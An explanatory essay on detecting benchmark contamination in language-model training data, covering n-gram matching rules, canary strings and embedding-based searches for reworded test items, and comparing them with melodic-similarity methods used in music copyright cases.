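Fifty characters are only ten tokens here, so a whole string can fit inside an unchanged run of 12 tokens. But the three strings start at random places, so the search has about an even chance of finding the copy with three changes. PaLM's rule uses short n-grams but still misses that copy, because it requires 70% of them to match.

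Rules that count words can't be compared directly with rules that count tokens. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so GPT-3's 13 words are about 17 tokens, while a run of 8 tokens is about 6 words. Counting characters gives the same length however a developer splits the text into tokens.

### Matches that don't come from the test

Short n-grams catch more altered copies, but they also match text unrelated to the benchmark. Singh and colleagues found this especially in maths word problems, where a harmless scene-setting phrase such as "a mosaic with chips of" also occurs in the training data. Benchmarks with questions generated from templates have a similar problem, because a phrase like "is to the left of the red ball" appears in many items. Under the most lenient settings, the search could flag up to about 90% of the items in three maths and programming benchmarks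 as appearing in the Pile, a public training set, although the models trained on it got no measurable benefit from the flagged items.

A basic n-gram search has no equivalent of a musicologist's check for prior art, so it counts a phrase found in a million documents as much as a phrase found in only one. Weighting phrases by rarity is one remedy.

Quoted passages cause a bigger error. A reading test might quote 150 tokens from Wikipedia and add a 20-token question. If the Wikipedia article is in the training data but the question is not, 88% of the item's tokens match, and the item would count as dirty under Llama 2's rule even though neither the question nor the answer was leaked. This error probably explains part of GPT-3's results, in which an any-match rule flagged about nine in ten items of DROP, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. An evaluator can avoid it by removing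 the quoted passage before the search.

It is harder to decide whether to search for the answer as well. A search for the question alone will flag questions that were posted on a forum without their answers. A search for the answer alone is useless when the answer is something like "55", which appears in many unrelated texts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, therefore required both. They looked up 513 MMLU questions with a web search engine and flagged a question if the result snippets contained more than 30% of its 8-grams and also the correct answer, word for word. This flagged 13.8% of the questions, and a further 40.7% had some overlap with the snippets. They searched the web because the developers of the models they tested don't publish their training data, so these figures describe what was available online, not what any model was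 trained on.

Requiring the answer to appear too can cause both false positives and false negatives. MMLU answers are often short, common phrases that may turn up in the snippets by chance. The check would also miss a page containing the question and a differently worded solution, although a model could learn the answer from it.

### What a comparison of the rules found

Until 2024, developers mostly chose n and the threshold without testing alternatives. Singh and colleagues compared four scoring rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models (four from the first Llama series and three Pythia models) whose training data they could search. In their method, ConTAM, they judge a rule by its estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the rule leaves unflagged. If the flagged items gave the model no advantage, the researchers treat them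 as false matches.

By this standard, 8 was the best n for nearly every benchmark. The other values tested, 10, 13 and 20, all missed items on which the models did better. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of the items had at least one match with n = 8 but only 33.8% with n = 10. For the largest Llama model, the 8-grams showed a larger gain than the longer n-grams, which never showed more than about 4 points. This doesn't prove that 8 is ideal, since the researchers didn't try anything shorter.

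They also tested whether to ignore n-grams that occur only a few times in the training data. Even raising the minimum from one occurrence to five either excluded items that had apparently helped the model or made no difference, although a model might be expected to learn little from a single sentence among a trillion tokens.

The longest-match rule, which the team introduced, did best overall. It detected a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, against 37 for the next best rule. It was the only rule that detected any significant gain on GSM8K and two other benchmarks of maths and programming. This makes sense if scattered stock phrases cause most of the false matches there, because the other rules add those phrases together and the longest-match rule does not.

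It did worse on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Evaluators score the test by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each continuation. A familiar phrase in the correct continuation can raise its probability, even if the phrase comes from an unrelated document, so several short matches may help more than one long match. When the researchers counted only matches within the answer, the results on HellaSwag and PIQA improved. But they doubt that such matches are really contamination and suspect they reveal a flaw in this scoring method.

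Allowing mismatched tokens, as Llama 2's rule does, raised individual scores but hardly changed the order of the items from least to most contaminated. This may be partly because the rule allows only for replaced tokens. If a web page inserts or omits a word, all later tokens shift and the program can't extend the match past that point.

No single threshold worked for every benchmark. With the longest-match rule, the best threshold was about 0.11 for GSM8K and about 0.2 for MATH, a set of competition problems. A GSM8K item was therefore flagged if a single matching run covered slightly more than a tenth of it. The best thresholds varied much less between models on the same benchmark. An evaluator who borrows a threshold from another benchmark may flag far too many items or far too few.

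Singh and colleagues conclude that the rules for GPT-3 and PaLM were probably too strict about what counts as contamination, which could explain why those developers found little effect. That is plausible, but they chose the thresholds that made the gain stand out most clearly from chance, which favours settings that show an effect. They also compared flagged with unflagged items instead of retraining a model without the flagged ones. If common material is both easier and more often flagged, some of the apparent gain comes from the questions being easier.

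In one of their examples, a GSM8K item, the model must work out how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data was the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles", in a text about 84 cars. The two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. The researchers think the match is probably genuine, and the unusual number does suggest a related problem. But larger models solve more such problems anyway, so the result is little evidence that the match helped. The researchers concede that single items are too noisy to show whether a match helped, and rely on groups of items instead.

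### How developers search now

Meta applied these findings to its next series. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports overlap scores based on 8-grams and sets a separate threshold for each benchmark, at the point where the estimated gain was largest. Even so, the search flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with virtually no effect on performance. On some other benchmarks, including a harder version of MMLU, so many items had high overlap scores that too few clean ones remained for a useful estimate of the gain.

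The Olmo 3 team also filters its training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, a collection of logic puzzles, in the data for the reward-based part of post-training. The Olmo team reports scores on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error. Almost any n-gram search should find exact copies, so the team more likely made a mistake in where or how it ran the search than in its choice of matching rule. An evaluator who reads that a developer "decontaminated" its data should ask which datasets the search covered.

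Anthropic describes its procedure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model in November 2025. For multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, it removed any document that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs. This rule removes copies of the test file but keeps a blog post that discusses four of the questions. For longer items, Anthropic removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-grams with a benchmark.

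A document can fall below the 40% threshold with only a few changes to the test item it contains. A 400-token item has 381 20-grams, and changing one token can break 20 of them. If the percentage refers to the item's own 20-grams, twelve well-spaced changes leave 141 intact, or 37%, so the document stays in the training data with 97% of the item's tokens unchanged.

Anthropic also filtered out documents that carried special markers, and staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks, but test items still got through. One question from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, asks for a probability in lowest terms and then for the sum of its numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 made a mistake and got 27,903/32,768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer, which comes from 109/128. Anthropic took this as a sign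 of memorization, searched the training data again, and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers.

Anthropic's next report on the series, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, refers back to the same procedure. It gives a score of 99.79% on the 2025 competition and warns that contamination may have inflated it. That warning is more useful than a statement that the developer filtered its data. The main gap in all these searches is rephrased questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the published methods on reworded duplicates, no method removed more than 6.5% of them.

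Outsiders can run the same kind of search only on public training sets. Deng and colleagues list several tools for this, including Gaia, a search engine for four large text collections, and WIMBD, a set of 16 programs for examining what such collections contain.

### Canary strings

Benchmark designers can make the search easier by adding a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters that would never occur by chance, to every file. A developer then only has to remove the documents that contain it. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own, so a developer who filters for the original also removes benchmarks they don't know about. A canary string can also protect material that an n-gram search would miss, such as an essay that explains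 a test question in new words, if the writer includes it.

A canary string also works as evidence, like the second hairline on the mannequin head, because a model that reproduces it must have been trained on text containing it. According to the post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all done so. But articles about AI testing also contain the string, so reproducing it doesn't prove that a model was trained on test items.

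The main limit of canary strings is that they depend on cooperation. People who copy a question into a forum or a homework site usually omit the marker, so a document without one may still contain test items. Developers also have to choose to filter out documents that contain it. Google does not, and instead searches for the text of the benchmark questions. According to the post, this is weaker because it misses discussions and other material that the markers would have caught. A commenter who cites direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger because it finds questions with or without markers. Each method catches documents that the other misses, and even the commenter would prefer to use both.

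Anthropic filters its training data for canary strings, so it is odd that Opus 4.5 can reproduce one, and the company's published account does not explain how the string got in. Anthropic still asks people who write benchmarks to include canary strings. It also asks people who run the benchmarks to attach the strings to the models' answers, because some of the AIME material that got past its filters consisted of such answers.

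## The same search on melodies, with rare sequences counting for more

A basic n-gram search weights matches on stock phrases and unusual phrases equally, and Parsons's count of matching notes in *Selle v. Gibb* had the same fault. In 2009 Pendzich and Müllensiefen published a way of comparing melodies that gives more weight to rarer shared sequences. They borrowed much of it from text search, so an evaluator can apply it to test questions with little change.

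### Turning a melody into weighted sequences

The method replaces the notes of a melody with the intervals between them, counted in semitones (the smallest steps on a piano). In C major, "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins C C G G A A G, which gives the intervals 0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2. In another key every note would change but the intervals would not, so the expert doesn't have to move the songs to a common key first. The intervals leave out rhythm, which Pendzich and Müllensiefen planned to add later.

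A program then cuts the list of intervals into n-grams, as it would a sentence. The first two lines of "Twinkle" have 14 notes, which give 13 intervals and 12 overlapping pairs of intervals, nine of them different. Pendzich and Müllensiefen used runs of one to four intervals and took a weighted average of the results, but pairs are enough to show how the method works.

Each n-gram τ gets a weight called its *inverse document frequency*, a standard tool of text search. For a collection C of melodies, it is

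$$\mathrm{IDF}_C(\tau) = \log\frac{\text{number of melodies in } C}{\text{number of melodies in } C \text{ that contain } \tau}.$$

A sequence that occurs in every melody has a weight of log 1, which is zero, and the weight grows as the sequence gets rarer. The collection here was a database of 14,063 pop songs. The table gives the weights for "Twinkle", and the last column is calculated back from them, assuming natural logarithms.

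| Pair of intervals | Times in "Twinkle" | Weight | Share of pop songs containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +7 | 1 | 1.57 | 21% |
| +7, 0 | 1 | 1.36 | 26% |
| −1, 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 48% |
| 0, −1 | 1 | 0.51 | 60% |
| +2, 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 0, +2 | 1 | 0.23 | 79% |
| −2, 0 | 2 | 0.22 | 80% |
| −2, −2 | 1 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 0, −2 | 3 | 0.16 | 85% |

The pair (0, +7) is a repeated note followed by a large jump up, as in the first three notes of the song. It counts about ten times as much as (0, −2), a repeated note followed by a step down, which most pop songs contain.

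Some versions of the measure also use *term frequency*, the share of a melody's n-grams that are of a given kind. The pair (0, −2) accounts for 3 of the 12 pairs, or 25%. (The researchers' own worked example has 33%, because it divides by the nine different pairs instead of all twelve. The weights in the table don't depend on this.)

### Comparing two songs

To compare the songs, Pendzich and Müllensiefen adapted a formula that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 for how people judge similarity. Let s be the set of n-grams in the plaintiff's song and t the set in the defendant's, and let W be the total weight of a set. The similarity is

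$$\sigma(s,t) = \frac{W(s \cap t)}{W(s \cap t) + \alpha\, W(s \setminus t) + \beta\, W(t \setminus s)}.$$

The numerator is the weight of the sequences the two songs share. The denominator is that weight plus α times the weight of the sequences found only in the plaintiff's song and β times the weight of those found only in the defendant's.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the result is the share of the plaintiff's song that also occurs in the defendant's. The nine pairs in "Twinkle" have a total weight of 5.26. A later song that shares only the two pairs around the big jump has 22% of the pairs but 56% of the weight. One that shares only the five most common pairs has 56% of the pairs but 21% of the weight. An unweighted count would rank the second song as more similar to "Twinkle" than the first.

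The choice of α and β can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the song that shares the big jump is longer than "Twinkle", and its pairs weigh 12 in total.

| Reference | α | β | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's song | 1 | 0 | 2.93 / 5.26 = 56% |
| Defendant's song | 0 | 1 | 2.93 / 12 = 24% |
| Both songs | 1 | 1 | 2.93 / 14.33 = 20% |

With the plaintiff's song as the reference, a defendant can't lower the score by adding new material around what was copied. Müllensiefen and Cason, in *Singing from the same sheet*, support this choice with an English case about fabric designs, *Designers Guild v Russell Williams*, which held that whether a part is substantial depends on "its importance to the copyright work", not to the defendant's work. They also compare the rarity weights to the rule that copyright doesn't protect commonplaces. In *Creagh v. Hit and Run*, for instance, the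 disputed notes were the first three of the minor scale. On the 20 cases of the 2009 study, the versions that used the plaintiff's song as the reference agreed best with the courts.

An evaluator has to make the same choice. If a 40-token question appears whole in a web page of 10,000 tokens, the overlap is 100% of the question but only 0.4% of the page. It makes more sense to measure overlap as a share of the question, since a model can learn the answer however much other text surrounds it. A developer who reports removing documents with "more than 40% overlap" should therefore say whether that means 40% of the question or of the document.

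This choice has a drawback in both fields. A long song or document contains more sequences, so it will match more of the reference by accident. Rarity weights reduce this problem because most accidental matches are on common sequences, but a long enough document will also contain some rare ones.

### How often the measures agreed with the courts

Pendzich and Müllensiefen tested their method on 20 US cases from 1970 to 2005 in which melody was the deciding issue. The plaintiff won 7 and lost 13. For each version of the measure, they found the cut-off that best separated the two groups and counted how many verdicts it matched. The best version matched 18, or 90%. Always guessing "no infringement" would have matched 13, or 65%.

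Later studies mostly used a simpler measure, *percent melodic identity*, which has no rarity weights. A program written for comparing genetic sequences lines up the two melodies, ignoring rhythm, and counts the notes that agree. If there are ID of them and the melodies have L₁ and L₂ notes, the measure is

$$\mathrm{PMI} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{ID}}{(L_1 + L_2)/2}.$$

In 2018 Patrick Savage and colleagues tested this method on the same 20 cases, and it matched the verdict in 16. The rarity weights may explain the two additional matches, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

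Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement*, used 14 of those cases and three from Japan. They also tried Musly, a program that compares recordings mostly by timbre and rhythm. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, repeated the work on a larger set from seven jurisdictions, including disputes about lyrics and rhythm. They also asked 51 people, few of them musicians, to rate how similar the songs were. Some heard the full recordings, while others heard only the melodies and read the lyrics.

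| Cases | Always guessing the commoner verdict | Method | Verdicts matched at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2009) | 13 (65%) | Rarity-weighted n-grams | 18 (90%) |
| The same 20 (2018) | 13 (65%) | Percent melodic identity | 16 (80%) |
| 17 (2020) | 9 (53%) | Percent melodic identity | 12 (71%) |
| 17 (2020) | 9 (53%) | Musly | 12 (71%) |
| 40 (2023) | 22 (55%) | Percent melodic identity | 30 (75%) |
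| 40 (2023) | 22 (55%) | Musly | 27 (68%) |
| 40 (2023) | 22 (55%) | Listeners to full recordings | 33 (83%) |

The listeners' 83% comes from pooling their ratings and then choosing a cut-off, just as for the programs. When the listeners had to say whether the second song infringed, they agreed with the court only 58% of the time on average, mainly because they were reluctant to find infringement.

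### A cut-off chosen on the cases it is tested on

All the figures in the last column overstate how well the measures would predict new verdicts, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same verdicts they tested it on. A cut-off chosen this way always does at least as well as guessing the more common verdict every time, because it can be set so high or so low that every case falls on the same side. If a measure ranked the 20 cases of the 2009 study at random, the best cut-off would still match almost 14 verdicts on average.

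It would match 18 only about once in 400 tries. Pendzich and Müllensiefen compared eight measures and the best one scored 90%, so the chance of getting a result this good by luck rises to at most 2%. Melodic similarity therefore probably has something to do with how courts decided these cases. But 90% is not a good estimate of how the method would do on a new case, because the cut-off was set using these same cases.

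The 2020 result is much weaker. Yuan and colleagues put the chance of matching 12 or more of the 17 verdicts by luck at 26%, and wrote that choosing the cut-off this way had "probably overfit" their results. They recommended setting the cut-off on some cases and testing it on others, but the 2023 study used all 40 cases for both. Between the two studies, the best cut-off for percent melodic identity changed little, from 46.8% to 44.6%, but Musly's rose from 32.8% to 43%, so the first study's Musly cut-off would have been wrong for the second.

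This is a small version of the problem with contaminated benchmarks, since the method was developed using the answers to its own test. Evaluators run the same risk when they choose an n-gram threshold by the size of the gain it shows.

The transcriptions are another source of error. While preparing the 2020 study, the researchers found that some of the melodies from 2009 had wrong notes or covered only half of the disputed passage. With corrected melodies and a partly different set of cases, the results for percent melodic identity changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in three, compared with 2018.

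Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these tests, collecting 108 cases for *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*. They cut melodies into frequently recurring sequences of varying length, gave each sequence a learned list of numbers, and averaged these over the song. Weighting by rarity or by term frequency alone tended to make the results worse, while combining the weights with a version of Tversky's measure improved them. Rarity weights therefore don't always improve results, though this doesn't refute the 2009 method, which never averaged sequences in this way. Their best settings matched 94% of verdicts on the 17 cases of the 2020 study and 79% on 39 of the 40 cases from 2023. They used different settings for the two sets, so these figures have the same weakness as the earlier ones.

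### Verdicts as an answer key

Matching every verdict would not show that a method detects copying, because verdicts can also depend on facts outside the melodies. In *Selle v. Gibb*, 63% of the notes matched by the 2020 count, well above the cut-off, but Selle lost for lack of access, which no comparison of the two melodies could reveal. The researchers therefore had to score the program as wrong, even though it had measured the similarity correctly.

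The methods look mediocre partly because the researchers tested them mostly on hard cases. Parties with a very strong or very weak case usually settle or give up, so the cases that reach a verdict tend to be doubtful. One exception in the data is a Japanese dispute over the song "M.A.K.E.", whose melody was 100% identical to an earlier song's. The publisher admitted infringement and dismissed the songwriter. Unrelated songs are also easy to judge. When the 2020 study paired songs at random, listeners almost always judged correctly that neither had copied the other.

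Yuan and colleagues suggest altering songs deliberately so that the degree of copying is known. That would provide an answer key, like the test items that Magar and Schwartz planted in BERT's training data. But *Music Plagiarism Detection* (2026) warns that systems trained on such copies are likely to learn the artificial changes and do poorly on real disputes.

In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2023) asks why programs should aim to agree with the courts, and would count disagreement with the "Blurred Lines" verdict in a program's favor. McBrearty's main musical objection is that a melody loses much of its meaning without the harmony under it. The 2023 study compared a phrase from "Got To Give It Up" with one from "Blurred Lines" and found that 45% of the notes agreed. But Gaye sings his phrase over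 the tonic, the stable home chord, while the "Blurred Lines" phrase is over the dominant, the chord that leads a listener to expect a return home. The same pitch has a different harmonic role in each song, so a count of matching notes makes the phrases seem more alike than they are.

This objection also applies to the 2009 method, since two songs can share a rare sequence of intervals over quite different chords. The better results with full recordings fit McBrearty's argument but don't prove it, because a recording also includes the singer's voice and the instruments. These can sway listeners, although they are mostly not part of the composition.

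### Stock phrases and distinctive phrases in a test question

Rarity weights work the same way on text. PyPI's *Contamination Detection*, the documentation for a search tool called decon, shows a web document that contains, word for word, a physics question about a silvered plano-convex lens. The web document lists two possible answers, neither of which is the reference answer, so a model trained on it would have seen the question without the solution. Suppose a similar test item reads, *Which of the following statements is not true of a plano convex lens of focal length 20 cm?* It has 18 words and therefore eleven 8-grams.

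One training document shares only the first eight words with this item, and another shares only the last eight. Both match one 8-gram out of 11, so every scoring rule that ignores rarity gives them the same score. The next table adds made-up but plausible counts for a collection of a million documents and assumes that each of the other nine 8-grams occurs in one document.

| Shared phrase | Documents containing it | Weight | Share of 8-grams | Share of weight |
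|---|---|---|---|---|
| "which of the following statements is not true" | 20,000 | 3.9 | 9% | 3% |
| "plano convex lens of focal length 20 cm" | 4 | 12.4 | 9% | 9% |

The first match now counts for a third as much as the second. The weighting barely changes the score of the distinctive phrase, because most eight-word sequences are rare. In text, rarity weights therefore mainly lower the scores of stock phrases, whereas in melodies they distinguish between sequences that are all fairly common. With shorter n-grams, the weights would vary more in text too.

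The formula can mislead when applied to contamination. If a thousand websites copied the lens question, the distinctive phrase would occur in a thousand documents and its weight would fall from 12.4 to 6.9. The search would then discount the match even though the copies gave the model more chances to see the question. A musicologist avoids this by counting only earlier songs as prior art, and an evaluator can do much the same by taking the counts from documents older than the benchmark. The pop database used in 2009, however, covers music from the 1950s onwards, so its counts for a 1963 song such as "He's So Fine" include later songs that may have borrowed from it.

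Counting every phrase in trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation, so some tools estimate a phrase's rarity from the frequencies of its individual words. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. For each passage, it multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens, then keeps the passages with the smallest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. When the team kept the longest passages instead, the training documents containing them were less relevant to the answer.

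This shortcut can overestimate or underestimate how rare a phrase is. "Securities and Exchange Commission" contains fairly uncommon words but is a stock phrase, while a distinctive sentence made of everyday words looks ordinary. Liu and colleagues also judged the results by how relevant the documents were, not by whether they contained a test item or raised a score.

A cruder approach gives common material no weight. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training set, deletes very common words such as "the" and "of" from benchmark questions and filters out exam instructions and other boilerplate before forming 13-grams. It also discards any 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's practice questions, which removes phrases that come from a shared template.

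But deleting common words makes the search more fragile. If half the words in a 30-word question are common, 15 remain, and these form only three 13-grams. Changing one word near the middle breaks all three.

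## Finding test questions that were reworded or translated

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the task is to find her daily earnings. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reworded version in which the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them for her "morning meal". The numbers and the answer, $18, stay the same. But the two versions never share more than four words in a row, so a search for 8-grams or 13-grams finds nothing. A musicologist can match a melody that has been moved to another key because its intervals stay the same, but no comparable rule undoes a rewording.

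A model can learn the answers from reworded questions almost as well as from the originals. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on reworded test questions, its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. This was an extreme case, since the model trained only on reworded test items and went through the MMLU set 16 times.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

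To find reworded questions, evaluators use an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The evaluator embeds every test item and every training text, then retrieves the training texts closest to each item.

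A high similarity score may only mean that two texts are about the same subject. Yang and colleagues found that no single cut-off worked across MMLU. A cut-off of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. They therefore added a second step where a strong language model (GPT-4, in their searches) reads each retrieved pair and decides whether the two are the same question.

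They tested the methods on 100 pairs of matching questions and 100 random pairs. The table gives each method's F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged pairs that match) and R is recall (the share of matching pairs that the method flags). A perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Reworded in English: algebra, sociology, US history | Translated into Chinese: algebra, sociology, US history |
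|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| English embeddings, cut-off 0.5 | 0.985, 0.985, 0.805 | 0.179, 0.020, 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings, cut-off 0.5 | 0.934, 0.985, 0.111 | 0.939, 1, 0.985 |
| Embeddings, then a language model as judge | 0.960, 0.940, 0.970 | 0.990, 0.950, 0.980 |

Only the method with a judge did well in every column. But random pairs are easy to reject, and the judge would probably make more mistakes on a real training set, which contains many questions that are close to a test item without matching it.

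*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's models, describes a filter for post-training data that cuts texts into overlapping pieces and compares them with test questions by n-grams and embeddings. The filter sends a pair to a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, only if its cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or at least half of the test question's n-grams match. Developers who use a different embedding model can't simply copy the 0.75, because each model has its own scale. For the same programming tasks, Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.9 with one embedding model and 0.6 with another.

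Other developers still match only the wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an n-gram search that gives rare sequences more weight, and notes that it will not find paraphrased or translated items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a text search that tolerates swapped, added and missing words. It flagged 36 test items that an exact search had missed, which the team then checked by hand. A search like this should catch light edits, but probably not a question rewritten from scratch.

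### What a search of Olmo 3's training data found

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, more than earlier studies had searched. The text included all the post-training data but only a random 1% of the pretraining data, because they couldn't afford to embed the rest.

Researchers looked for duplicates of MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, and CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. For each test item, Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 close matches from each of five training datasets, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP task.

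They count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test item, however different the two look. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. Treating each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same textbook method solves both. Pairs like this, with the same algorithm but a different problem statement, made up 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP duplicates, while ordinary paraphrases in the same language made up 10% and 19%.

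Many MBPP tasks are also so basic that they would turn up in any large collection of code. One task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function that does this. A musicologist would treat such a function as prior art. The 100% figure therefore shows that Olmo 3 had plenty of practice on tasks like these, but it doesn't show that anyone leaked the benchmark.

### How often the judge is wrong

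To check the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that were nearly identical or posed the same task in different words. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training text posed a more general problem that includes the test item. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly marked, and because they did not search most of the pretraining data.

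The CodeForces search may still overstate the result, because it gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of non-duplicates, a problem with no duplicates has a 63% chance of being falsely matched at least once in 100 pairs. The researchers checked only 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind, too few to rule out a 1% error rate. The second judge should remove many of these errors, but the published error rates are for the first.

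The MBPP result is much more reliable. About 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could produce, and the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of the tasks. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems. That figure leaves out many real duplicates, but it depends much less on the judge's rare errors than the 75.9% figure does.

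### Why published filters miss these duplicates

The researchers then ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The table gives the share that each removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-grams | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |
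| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the pairs. Most of the pairs state different problems, so a filter that compares words couldn't be expected to match them. The Olmo team had also already filtered its data, which would have removed some of the easiest duplicates to catch. The filters would do better on a mixture of exact copies and light paraphrases. Still, a developer that has run only an n-gram filter can't claim that its training data contain no equivalents of the test items.

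### Training on one half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on semantic duplicates raises benchmark scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both. A rise only on the half whose duplicates were used in training would suggest memorization, while a rise on both would suggest generalization. They also added a control benchmark of a related kind, on which scores should stay flat if the generalization is shallow.

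The MuSR questions used here are 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each, generated from diagrams of clues. The researchers made semantic duplicates by writing new stories from the same diagrams, sometimes after changing clues that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they reordered the clues, reworded them or moved the puzzle to a new subject. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate.

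| Benchmark | Duplicates | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
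| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whichever kind of duplicate the model saw. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the seen tasks, as memorization would, while semantic duplicates helped almost equally with both halves. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates did little or did harm. (Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that benchmark by accident, so many of its "unseen" puzzles were not really unseen.)

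These doses were high, so the researchers also tried a more realistic one. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the matches in the closest 0.1% of the data were duplicates, which is roughly 4 in every 10,000 training texts for each test item. The researchers mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training examples at that rate, using four for each of the 125 seen mysteries among 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates.

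For Olmo 3, about half of that gain comes from a decline in the clean comparison model. After five passes, the two versions were level on the unseen mysteries. By the tenth, the version with duplicates had reached 62.4%, while the clean one had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%. The results for Alibaba's two Qwen models are better evidence, because their clean versions improved too and still ended about 10 and 11 points behind. Calling the rate "realistic" is also generous, because it comes from beginners' programming tasks, which are very common, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched.

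### Shallow generalization or ordinary practice

The claim that the generalization is shallow depends on weak control benchmarks. The control for MuSR is TrueDetective, a set of harder mysteries on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A model may not show any improvement on a test it can barely do. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, asks science questions, so better puzzle-solving might not help there. Only MBPP had a control that was both similar and within the model's reach, the programming benchmark HumanEval. This was the experiment's best chance to detect wider learning, and the HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points when the model trained on semantic duplicates. The researchers report this exception and call the controls whose scores stayed flat only weak evidence.

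The model may also have improved on the unseen MuSR mysteries simply through practice, since duplicates of the other 125 gave it new problems of the same type. The researchers tried to rule this out by training on the non-duplicate texts closest to MuSR, which barely changed the score. But they had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in that data, so this training didn't give the model practice on mysteries. Training on newly generated mysteries unrelated to any test item would have been a better comparison.

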